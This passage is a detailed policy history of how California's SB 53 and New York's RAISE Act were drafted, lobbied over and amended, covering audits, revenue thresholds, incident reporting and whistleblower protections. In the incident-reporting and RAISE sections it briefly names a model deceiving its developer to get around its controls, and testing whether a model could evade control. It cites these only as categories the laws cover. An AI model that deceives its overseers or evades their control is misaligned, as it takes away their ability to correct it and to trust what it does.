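Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, before the group had made its recommendations, which were due that summer. According to KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*, the bill began as a statement of intent to set safeguards for frontier models, with details to follow in about a month. Wiener had been talking to supporters and critics of SB 1047 and to technology companies, most of which he declined to name. He said he might add "some or all" of the group's recommendations once they came out.

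The first detailed version of SB 53 contained only the two parts of SB 1047 that Wiener considered least controversial, the public computing cluster CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. He said in the October 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues that the plan was to get these two through the early stages and consider adding more once the expert group had reported. When the draft report came out in March, he told CalMatters that his office was deciding which recommendations to use.

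The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. On July 8, when the bill was already in the Assembly, Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Senate's committees had therefore not examined the provisions that made SB 53 a frontier AI bill, and Assembly staff did most of the scrutiny.

Two of SB 53's three outside sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, was founded in December 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the SB 1047 sponsor that critics had accused of writing that bill, did not sponsor SB 53, but its former senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, was now Encode AI's general counsel. In a July 9 press release, Encode AI (2025) presented the new provisions as carrying out the recommendations of the governor's experts.

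### From recommendations to bill text

A week later the bill reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose consultants had rewritten much of SB 1047 the year before. John Bennett prepared the committee's 53-page analysis, *SB 53* (2025), and quoted the experts' survey of the evidence at length beside the matching parts of the bill. He also proposed amendments, which Wiener accepted.

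| Subject | Report, June 17 | SB 53, July 8 | Committee amendments, July 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks, safeguards and testing | Publish a safety protocol, and a transparency report for each new model | Disclose the danger thresholds the developer uses |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report to the Attorney General within 15 days; the public may report | Report imminent danger to life within 24 hours; annual public summary |
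| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of danger even if no law was broken | Protects employees and contractors who report catastrophic risk | Include their reports in the annual summary |
| Outside evaluation | Encourage independent evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Disclose whether and how outsiders assess risks | Annual audits from 2030 |
| Developers covered | Do not rely on computing power alone; allow the measure to change | More than 10^26 operations; Attorney General may update the definition | Also require annual revenue above $100 million |

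A California bill can open with findings, which give the Legislature's reasons but impose no duties. Five of SB 53's findings repeat the report's wording almost exactly. A sixth draws on a passage in which Bommasani and colleagues listed "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key ways to increase transparency, but it leaves out third-party evaluations, which the bill's July 8 text did not require. Bennett's amendments added audits to the bill but did not restore the omitted words.

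The operative clauses follow the report less literally, though sometimes closely. The academics wanted the public to know how much access outside testers had before a model's release, how independent they were, and what the developer had stopped them from disclosing. The July text required developers to publish all of this. The academics also suggested judging a threshold by how early a developer could tell that it applied, how easy it was to measure, and whether outsiders could verify it. The bill required the Attorney General to consider the same points when redefining a "large developer".

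These matches show what the drafters had in front of them, but most of the underlying ideas were already in SB 1047. SB 53 mainly required developers to publish what they did about unreasonable risks, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed them. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047's liability-based approach "didn't fly". The report gave him a well-argued case for the parts of that bill that remained.

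The July text left out the recommendations on training data, which another California law already covered in part, and on tracking how people use models after release. It also had no safe harbor for researchers, and the committee's audits did not really fill that gap. The report is favourable to audits, but it mainly argued for evaluation by people with no commercial ties to the developer. Under the amendments, the developer would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety protocol. The auditor could find full compliance with a weak protocol, and an independent researcher who found a dangerous flaw would still have no protection against a ban.

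The revenue threshold fits the report even less well. Bennett quoted the report's criticism of relying on computing power, then proposed a second test based on the developer's revenue, which the committee took from Anthropic's July 7 transparency proposal. Bommasani and colleagues had accepted that a revenue test might suit a law meant to spare startups, which was one of Bennett's aims. But they had generally advised against company-level tests, because a small company can build a risky model.

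### What the academics left to others

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that their report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, also acknowledged that the report endorsed no specific bill. The report contains no draft clauses, and some commenters complained that the draft did not even define terms such as "adverse event" and "harm". Someone else had to choose the 15-day deadline, list the four kinds of incident that developers must report, and set the level of catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. (The committee lowered the first figure to 50.)

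A letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies, reprinted in the committee's analysis, gives some indication of who did this. It quotes the report's point that the public should be able to see how developers justify their safety decisions, and says this "forms the basis for 22757.12(c)(3)", one paragraph of the bill. The group probably helped write that paragraph or knew the people who did, though a careful reader of both documents could have made the same connection. As with SB 1047, no one has released the working drafts.

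Some academics did support the bill in their own names. Bengio praised it in Encode AI's press release, and Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher who had also reviewed the draft report, praised it in the release from Wiener's office. The University of California registered its support with the committee, but it was the planned home of CalCompute.

### Why the report protected the bill

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked his experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. By basing a bill on their report, Wiener could answer the objection with work Newsom himself had requested. Newsom could still veto the bill, but it would be awkward for him to say again that the evidence was missing. Advice from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, however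 good, could not have given Wiener this advantage, and by the end of the SB 1047 fight the group's involvement had become an argument against that bill.

The group's membership also made its recommendations hard for critics to dismiss as the work of AI safety activists. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person who was "more sympathetic", presumably meaning its three leaders.

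The report's effect is visible in the letters lobbyists sent to the committee in July. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, but they accepted the report as the standard and complained that the bill departed from it. They quoted its warnings about computing thresholds and small developers. They also wanted the bill to follow its advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The sponsors quoted the same report to show that the bill followed it. The two sides were now arguing about how to apply the report, a much narrower dispute than the one over SB 1047. However, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright and did not mention the report in its letter.

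This protection had limits. Newsom thanked the experts in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), the press release for the final report, but he did not mention SB 53 or commit to any bill. He used the report mainly to defend California's right to regulate AI while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The US Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 before Wiener announced his amendments.

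### Objections to the group

One reason to doubt the group's independence is that the governor chose its leaders just after vetoing a frontier AI bill, and by Wiener's count most of them had agreed with the governor. But Wiener, who had more cause than anyone to complain, said that they "did a lot of good work". Their recommendations also went further than a governor looking for an excuse to do nothing would have wanted.

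Ties to industry are another possible concern. CalMatters noted that Li had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. None of the 23 contributors or 24 reviewers was listed as working for an AI developer, but the list gives only their institutions, not their business interests. The group had promised commenters privacy and summarised the public comments anonymously, so readers cannot tell which changes companies asked for. It did name its expert reviewers, so the process was still more open than the private exchanges that produced most of SB 1047.

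The sharpest public criticism came from Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group. He told CalMatters that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see, and he feared it would slow down bills on harms that were already happening. He wanted the final version to give legislators more specific proposals. Koji Flynn-Do, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, was more positive and thought the draft had "something for people on both sides". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, also wanted more specific proposals but called the draft progress. Stein had a point, since the final report still left the specifics to legislators, but this also allowed Wiener, the sponsors and the committee to write rules for SB 53 that the academics might never have agreed on.

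From the other side, some commenters objected to the draft's comparison of AI companies with tobacco and oil companies that had hidden what they knew about the harm they caused. These commenters argued that AI companies already published safety reports and cooperated with outside testers. Bommasani and colleagues kept the comparisons in the final report but added that they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

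Several commenters also doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI at all. The group treated this as a question for future work. The July text sent incident reports to the Attorney General and let that office change the definition of a large developer. The Chamber of Commerce objected to giving power over the definition to an office without expertise in the subject.

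## How SB 53 was rewritten in its final weeks

When SB 53 reached Governor Newsom in September 2025, it no longer let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer, a power the Chamber of Commerce had opposed. It also no longer required audits, its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and it protected far fewer whistleblowers. All of these changes were made between August 29 and September 5, and nobody involved has said publicly who asked for each one.

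### When the audits left the bill

The audit requirement that the Assembly's privacy committee added in July stayed in the bill for six weeks. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025), Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry in late August, before a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On August 29 the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, read out decisions on 261 bills in one sitting. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), Wicks said in one sentence that the committee would remove the audits from SB 53 and raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. She gave no reason for either change.

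The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed SB 53's audit requirement a week before the September 5 changes, which came from a different committee. Later summaries group the two together. Appropriations' *Preliminary Results* (2025) list many bills as passing with "author's amendments" but SB 53 as passing "as amended". This suggests that the committee wanted the changes more than Wiener, the bill's author, did, though he may have agreed to them beforehand.

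Cost to the state doesn't explain much here, because developers would have paid for their own audits. In the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Annika Carlson estimated what the state would spend on incident reports, enforcement and CalCompute, but gave no separate figure for audits.

### The September 5 amendments

The second and larger round of amendments came on the Assembly floor on September 5. It changed the bill so much that the Assembly sent it back to the privacy committee, which held a hearing on September 11. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 59–7 the next day, the Senate agreed 29–8 on September 13, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

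John Bennett prepared both the committee's July analysis and the one for this hearing, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He listed 13 changes since July and said they were made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main changes, except for the whistleblower clause.

| Subject | July 17 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
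| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Incident reports | Go to the Attorney General | Go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
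| Theft of model weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if it causes death or injury |
| City and county rules | Allowed | Pre-empted |

The change to incident reporting is larger than it appears, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the final text require that harm has already happened. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model, for example, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state until someone was hurt. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't widen these definitions, since it applies only to events that already meet one of them.

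The amendments also excluded lawful federal government activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere, among other things, from the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature blocked cities and counties from applying their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks if they adopted those rules in 2025 or later. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot set stricter rules on these risks than the state does.

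One change made the bill broader. The July text put its safety duties only on developers above the revenue threshold. Under the final text, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish a short report on each new model. Wiener told the committee that these smaller companies would disclose "basic high level safety details", which overstated what the short report must contain. Bennett's list of its required contents includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, but nothing about dangers or testing.

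### What happened to the whistleblower clause

In July the whistleblower clause covered employees, contractors and others who dealt with a large developer. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 text, still mentions contractors. By September 5 the clause no longer covered contractors or most employees.

| | July 17 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
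| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees, contractors and others | Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| What danger they can report | Activities that pose a catastrophic risk | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Who can report a violation of SB 53 | Employees, contractors and others | Any employee, but not contractors |

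Bennett pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, whom companies hire to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it, had lost their protection. They are among the people most likely to notice a dangerous flaw. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role is also unprotected, unless the developer is breaking the law.

Much of the criticism overlooks that important exception. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. The first covers all employees who report a violation of SB 53, and the second covers only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The first tier comes largely from older law. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that California already protected employees who reported any violation of law, and that SB 53 added new legal requirements.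 One of them requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. For employees of large developers, this largely closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues found in whistleblower law, because a company that breaches its own safety policy now generally breaks the law too.

The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, investigated the amendments after Newsom signed the bill and published the most detailed criticism of the clause. It compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways and with California's law for health care. These other laws all protect contractors as well as employees and cover reports of hazards that break no law. Wiener had called SB 53 the first law he knew of to protect reports of such hazards, but these laws already did.

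SB 53 probably does give some protection before harm occurs, contrary to the outlet's other main claim. The clause uses the term "critical safety incident" to define which employees it covers. What those employees can report depends on a different term, "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" and which therefore includes harm that has not yet happened. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener in November whether protection applied before harm, he answered "before or after". He seems to have been right about covered employees, though the reporter took his answer as a sign that he did not know his own bill.

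Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the same reporter that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a flaw would do. The clause requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But Rosenberg's concern about scale is fair, because the danger has to reach the bill's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This part of the law doesn't protect a safety researcher who expects a flaw to kill ten people.

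The law also leaves unclear whose job counts as managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long and expensive litigation over the clause's many qualifications. An employee who has to win a lawsuit to find out whether the law covers them may well keep quiet.

### Who asked for the changes

Soon after the bill passed, the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments. He said he could not recall the details from the rush at the end of the session. The outlet then asked his office which people and organisations had been involved, and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." His chief of staff, legislative director and communications director did not answer repeated emails asking who had made the changes and why.

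Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, before the vote, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Such help can range from a few comments to finished clauses, and a company can give it without supporting the bill. Anthropic's lobbyist told the September 11 hearing that the company supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, but it did not claim credit for any of the wording. No other frontier developer appears among the registered supporters or opponents. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, he said that he could not speak for them.

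The clearest evidence that companies influenced the whistleblower clause comes from Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode AI, one of the bill's outside sponsors. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm they could suffer if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi did not name the companies or say that any of them had supplied the new definition.

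The final text did not include everything trade groups had publicly asked for. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, they argued that existing whistleblower law was enough. They also wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and a statement that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The text did not change again after September 5, so the groups did not get any of these changes.

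The governor's office was also involved, which the Public Press investigation did not report. Wiener said at the September 11 hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the floor amendments (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode AI testified that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Wiener said Newsom had offered no such input on SB 1047.

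Two of the amendments look like changes a governor's office would want, since they moved incident reports and the yearly review of definitions from the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, to departments that answer to the governor. The move was probably not meant to save money. The Department of Justice had expected to need about $2 million a year under the earlier text, and the California Legislature's later floor analysis put the Office of Emergency Services' new costs at possibly "the low millions of dollars annually". This evidence is only circumstantial, and it doesn't show who wanted contractors removed from the whistleblower clause.

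At the hearing, the chair allowed two witnesses per side, for two minutes each. Wiener went through many of the amendments but did not mention that the bill now protected a narrower group of whistleblowers. He said the protections would apply "more broadly", because they also covered smaller models. Bennett had noted in writing that contractors had been removed, but nobody on the committee asked about them, and the bill passed 12–1.

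### What the records exemption hides

The San Francisco Public Press also requested legislative records that might show who had influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released an archive of letters to committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows but does not require the Senate to withhold them. California's Legislative Open Records Act, which covers the Legislature in place of the state's ordinary public records law, exempts preliminary drafts and most correspondence with individual members and their aides. Letters in a committee's official file on a bill are generally public.

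A redline sent to a legislative director would help show who wrote a clause, because it contains the words an organisation wanted, whereas a letter to a committee shows the position it was willing to take in public. Outsiders can see that the Chamber objected in July to the Attorney General's power over definitions and that the power was gone by September, but not who wrote the replacement. They also cannot see which requests Wiener turned down, or whether a company, a trade group or the governor's staff first suggested the term "covered employee".

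The exemption protects advocacy groups as well as companies, so it covers any drafts that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent to Wiener's office for SB 1047. This is partly why the argument over who wrote that bill has never been settled. The exemption is optional, so the Senate could still release the SB 53 correspondence, and so could the people who wrote it.

### Was the narrower clause a fair trade?

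Critics see these amendments as part of a familiar pattern. A year before SB 53 passed, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators on AI bills, told a US Senate hearing that industry lobbyists turn well-meant language into "something that is meaningless" at the last minute. Rosenberg and the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, were disappointed by the final whistleblower clause. Rosenberg's group and the Signals Network had backed an early draft, and both were still on Bennett's list of supporters on September 11, so a legislator who relied on the list would have overestimated support for the new clause. Bennett warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the previous week.

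Gandhi defends the narrower clause as a balance. He argues that if too many people have protection, more of them may use it unfairly against their employers, and that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets. His argument would be more convincing if the bill had protected leaks to the press. The September 2 version still covered contractors, but it protected disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, so that clause would not have protected a contractor who took a trade secret to a newspaper.

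The stronger defence is that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. Billen told the committee that the amendments answered "good faith concerns" and described a consensus around the final bill. The Legislature probably did not need persuading, since the privacy committee had approved the July version, which included audits and contractors, with no votes against. The real obstacle was Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with broader whistleblower protections, though he did not give them as a reason. Wiener may have had to accept the narrower definition to get a signature if Newsom's staff insisted on it, but he may have given up more than he needed to if only companies asked for it.

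## New York's RAISE Act, from a legislator's own draft to the governor's rewrite

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, says he wrote the first draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in August 2024. He has a master's degree in computer science, so he needed less technical help than most legislators would. Andrew Gounardes led the bill in the Senate, and both houses passed it in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with that of California's SB 53. The law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 is mostly the California text, with a few stronger terms that Bores and Gounardes negotiated.

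### Bores's drafts and the developers' redlines

Bores worked in technology for nearly a decade before he won his seat in 2022. He joined Palantir, a data analytics company, as a data scientist, stayed almost five years and eventually led much of its government business. He also worked at an AI startup that used early versions of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its products "were not that great", he recalled, and the company failed. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025), he said that people often answered "So what?" when he mentioned his computer science degree during his first campaign, but that nobody has done so since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

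He gave the bill's timeline in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. He sent the August 2024 draft to all the major developers, and they returned redlines, copies marked with the changes they wanted. He wrote a second version in December and got another round of redlines. More came in after the bill became public in March 2025, and he amended it in May and again in June.

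Bores began work on his bill before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a January 2025 article from MIT Technology Review, describes an unpublished draft that reused parts of SB 1047 and tried to fix what critics had disliked. Bores left out the California bill's supervisory board, public computing cluster and requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. He kept the safety plans and outside audits. The published bill also had SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047's outside sponsors probably supplied much of that material, so some of their work reached New York whether or not they spoke to Bores.

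Bores has been more open about companies' involvement than Wiener's office was about SB 53. In March 2025 he said that every company "you can think of" had seen one or two drafts. In May, on "The RAISE Act," an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he said he had incorporated "probably 90%" of what companies and their associations had sent him. That is his own estimate, made when he was seeking votes. It counts all suggestions equally, so it could be accurate even if he rejected the changes companies cared about most. The redlines are not public, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

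In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that some groups had offered "very substantive engagement", but that venture capital groups in California had declined to exchange redlines and then spent money trying to kill the bill.

### What the bill lost before it passed

Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores asked developers in a memo to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill that both houses had passed by June 12 no longer included the third-party review or the protection for employees.

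The table compares the bill as Gounardes introduced it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the version that passed (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | No section |
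| Maximum fine | 5 percent of the developer's spending on training compute, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Harm that someone else causes with a model | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if the developer was a substantial factor and could have foreseen and prevented it |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | All covered | Covered if training cost more than $5 million |
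| Companies about to become large developers | Must publish a safety plan before training | No duty |

The March and June texts set the same maximum fines for a developer that had spent $200 million on compute. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text and up to $10 million under the June one, so the change helped the biggest companies most.

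MultiState quotes Bores as saying that the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct. Phillips-Robins and Singer also think existing law may apply (*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, 2026). MultiState reports that the audits were removed but gives no reason.

A developer's lawyers would ask for most of these changes, which fits Bores's account of taking their redlines, though nothing ties a particular change to a particular company. A few amendments made the bill stricter. The June text added the state's emergency services division to the agencies that receive incident reports, and required developers to test whether a model could evade their control. Still, by the time the governor proposed any changes, the bill had already lost half of what Bores first asked for.

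### What staff, lawyers and advocacy groups contributed

There is much less evidence about anyone else's part in the writing. Bores usually describes the drafts in the first person, but a legislator may do that even when an aide has done much of the work. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' press release, lists Bores's chief of staff, Anna Myers, and Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, as press contacts, but does not credit any aide with work on the text. Gounardes has said that he and Bores "carefully designed" the bill, but not who did which part.

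Each print of the bill carries a Legislative Bill Drafting Commission number. The Senate bill as introduced has LBD00047-07-5, the version that passed has LBD00047-14-5, and the 2026 bill that rewrote it has LBD00047-16-6. The last digit matches the year, and the middle pair probably counts versions. If so, the commission had handled seven versions by late March and 14 by June. That would mean a lot of revision, but it wouldn't show whether the commission's lawyers wrote clauses or only corrected them.

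The role of committee staff is just as hard to trace. The Assembly bill changed once in the Science and Technology committee and then once in Codes, while the Senate version changed twice in the Internet and Technology committee. The printed history lists these steps but not who wanted the amendments, whereas the California consultants who rewrote SB 1047 explained their changes in a public analysis.

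Advocacy groups may have contributed more to the bill's text than is publicly known. Labor groups, startups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Bores asked podcast listeners to email his office suggested improvements. No group has publicly said it wrote a clause, but New York has no equivalent of California's publicly named outside sponsors, so a group could supply text without leaving any sign of it. Bores also said he was in a group text with the legislators behind frontier AI bills in about six states.

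Bores knew the text well and answered questions about it for about 90 minutes in the Assembly debate. One member asked whether the bill would ignore a plane crash that killed 87 people, since its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries. Bores replied that existing law dealt with liability after an accident, and that the bill was about which extreme cases developers had to plan for.

### How a chapter amendment works

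In most states, a governor who dislikes a bill's wording has to get it changed before the final vote, as Newsom's administration did with SB 53. New York's governor can negotiate changes after the vote, through a follow-up bill known as a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, a guide from a government watchdog group, explains most of the process.

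The governor's rewrite begins after both houses have passed the original bill. The RAISE Act waited nearly six months until Hochul requested its delivery in December. The governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill, veto it or agree on changes, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The governor's office sends the bill's authors a redline.

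The negotiation is closed to the public and usually involves the governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's authors and their staffs. Companies, advocacy groups and the agency that would run the new law can lobby for changes, but they do not normally take part in the talks.

If the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill, usually with a memo that describes the coming changes in general terms. The public may not see the new wording until the next session, when the original authors typically introduce the chapter amendment under a new bill number. Both houses pass it and the governor signs it, mostly between January and March. Until the amendment is signed, the original bill is the law. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the deal is only a handshake agreement, but the group had never heard of a chapter amendment that failed.

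The bill's sponsors negotiate under the threat of a veto, when they can no longer change the bill in committee. Legislators vote again, but on terms their leaders have already accepted.

Bores had presented this as an advantage. In May 2025 he told his podcast interviewer that the version passed in June "doesn't have to be the final version" and that the bill could still take account of whatever happened in AI by December. He offered to use a better definition of a frontier model if industry and academics agreed on one.

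### Hochul's replacement text

Hochul's redline, which reached the bill's authors in the second week of December, crossed out the entire bill. Two people who had reviewed it described it to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, and one said the message was "Take it or leave it." City & State obtained the draft and reported in *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* that its new language was "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53.

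The bill's sponsors had wanted a law stronger than California's, and legislative leaders would not accept an exact copy of it. For several days a veto looked likely. The two sides then reached a deal, and Hochul signed the original bill on December 19.

Hochul's approval memo justified the changes by objecting that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, which predates the redline, gives this some support. It found that SB 53 set out the contents of a safety plan in more detail, while the RAISE Act might leave companies less sure of what would satisfy it. But vagueness doesn't explain every change, since the RAISE Act already defined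 large developers by a dollar figure, which Hochul replaced with another dollar figure.

A second argument for the swap was uniformity. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State that if New York had a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard." President Trump was signing an executive order against state AI laws at about the same time, and matching rules in two large states would weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Yet the redline may have gone further than Tech:NYC asked. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language in negotiations, and that Hochul's draft did not reflect those preferences.

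Hochul's office therefore chose the new text but wrote little of it. The words came from the negotiations over SB 53 in Sacramento.

### What the authors won back

Accounts of the deal differ, partly because most appeared before the final wording was public. The table compares the passed bill and Hochul's proposal with the 2026 chapter amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

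| Subject | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Chapter amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents covered | Includes events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Developers with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
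| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
| New state office | None | None reported | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment repeals the article that the Legislature passed and adds a new one, so in form Hochul got the full replacement she had asked for. That does not show how much the original bill's drafters contributed to the new text.

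City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* describes the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a significant reversal. New York officials will learn of incidents sooner than California's do, and the clock can start once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. But the amendment keeps SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, so developers will have to report only the same few kinds as in California. The June bill would have covered a theft of model weights that showed only an increased risk of critical harm.

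The governor's rewrite removed the bill's spending test, which was meant to cover companies that train powerful models but sell little, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and Chinese developers with lower revenues. As in California, frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model. However, the clause on fines mentions only large frontier developers, so the law sets no comparable penalty for smaller ones that ignore those duties.

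The National Law Review reported that the June definition's $100 million cost test and its coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, would also survive. The amendment contains neither. Distillation was a concern because China's DeepSeek had reportedly used it.

The amendment removed the entire ban on deploying unsafe models. The June bill had defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the ban covered more than public release. The amendment also dropped requirements that developers put in place safeguards against unreasonable risk and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. These changes got less notice in the press. The amendment does not require developers to give a warning in their safety plans instead, although City & State wrote that it would.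 A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and must follow its own safety framework. The law would not stop it from releasing a model that had failed a test if that framework allowed the release.

New York's new state office is probably the authors' largest gain. SB 53 gave its work to existing agencies. The New York office can write regulations, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the law now lists. From 2028 it must produce a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the law. Large developers pay its costs, and every two years they must file a statement that names their main owners. The office could widen disclosure without a new bill, but its power to add requirements covers information and would hardly extend to a ban on release.

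Neither the June bill nor SB 53 had an office like this, so the clauses creating it were written during or after the December talks. In their press release, the sponsors list the office among the law's advances over California's but don't say who proposed or drafted it. The governor's staff could have written the clauses as easily as the Legislature's staff, since the department answers to the governor.

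The bill's sponsors also won small changes in wording. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each kind of risk, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. These edits could matter if the attorney general sues over a vague plan. The law also keeps the June bill's exemption for academic research at universities and its limit to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. MultiState thinks the geographic limit could help the law withstand a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce.

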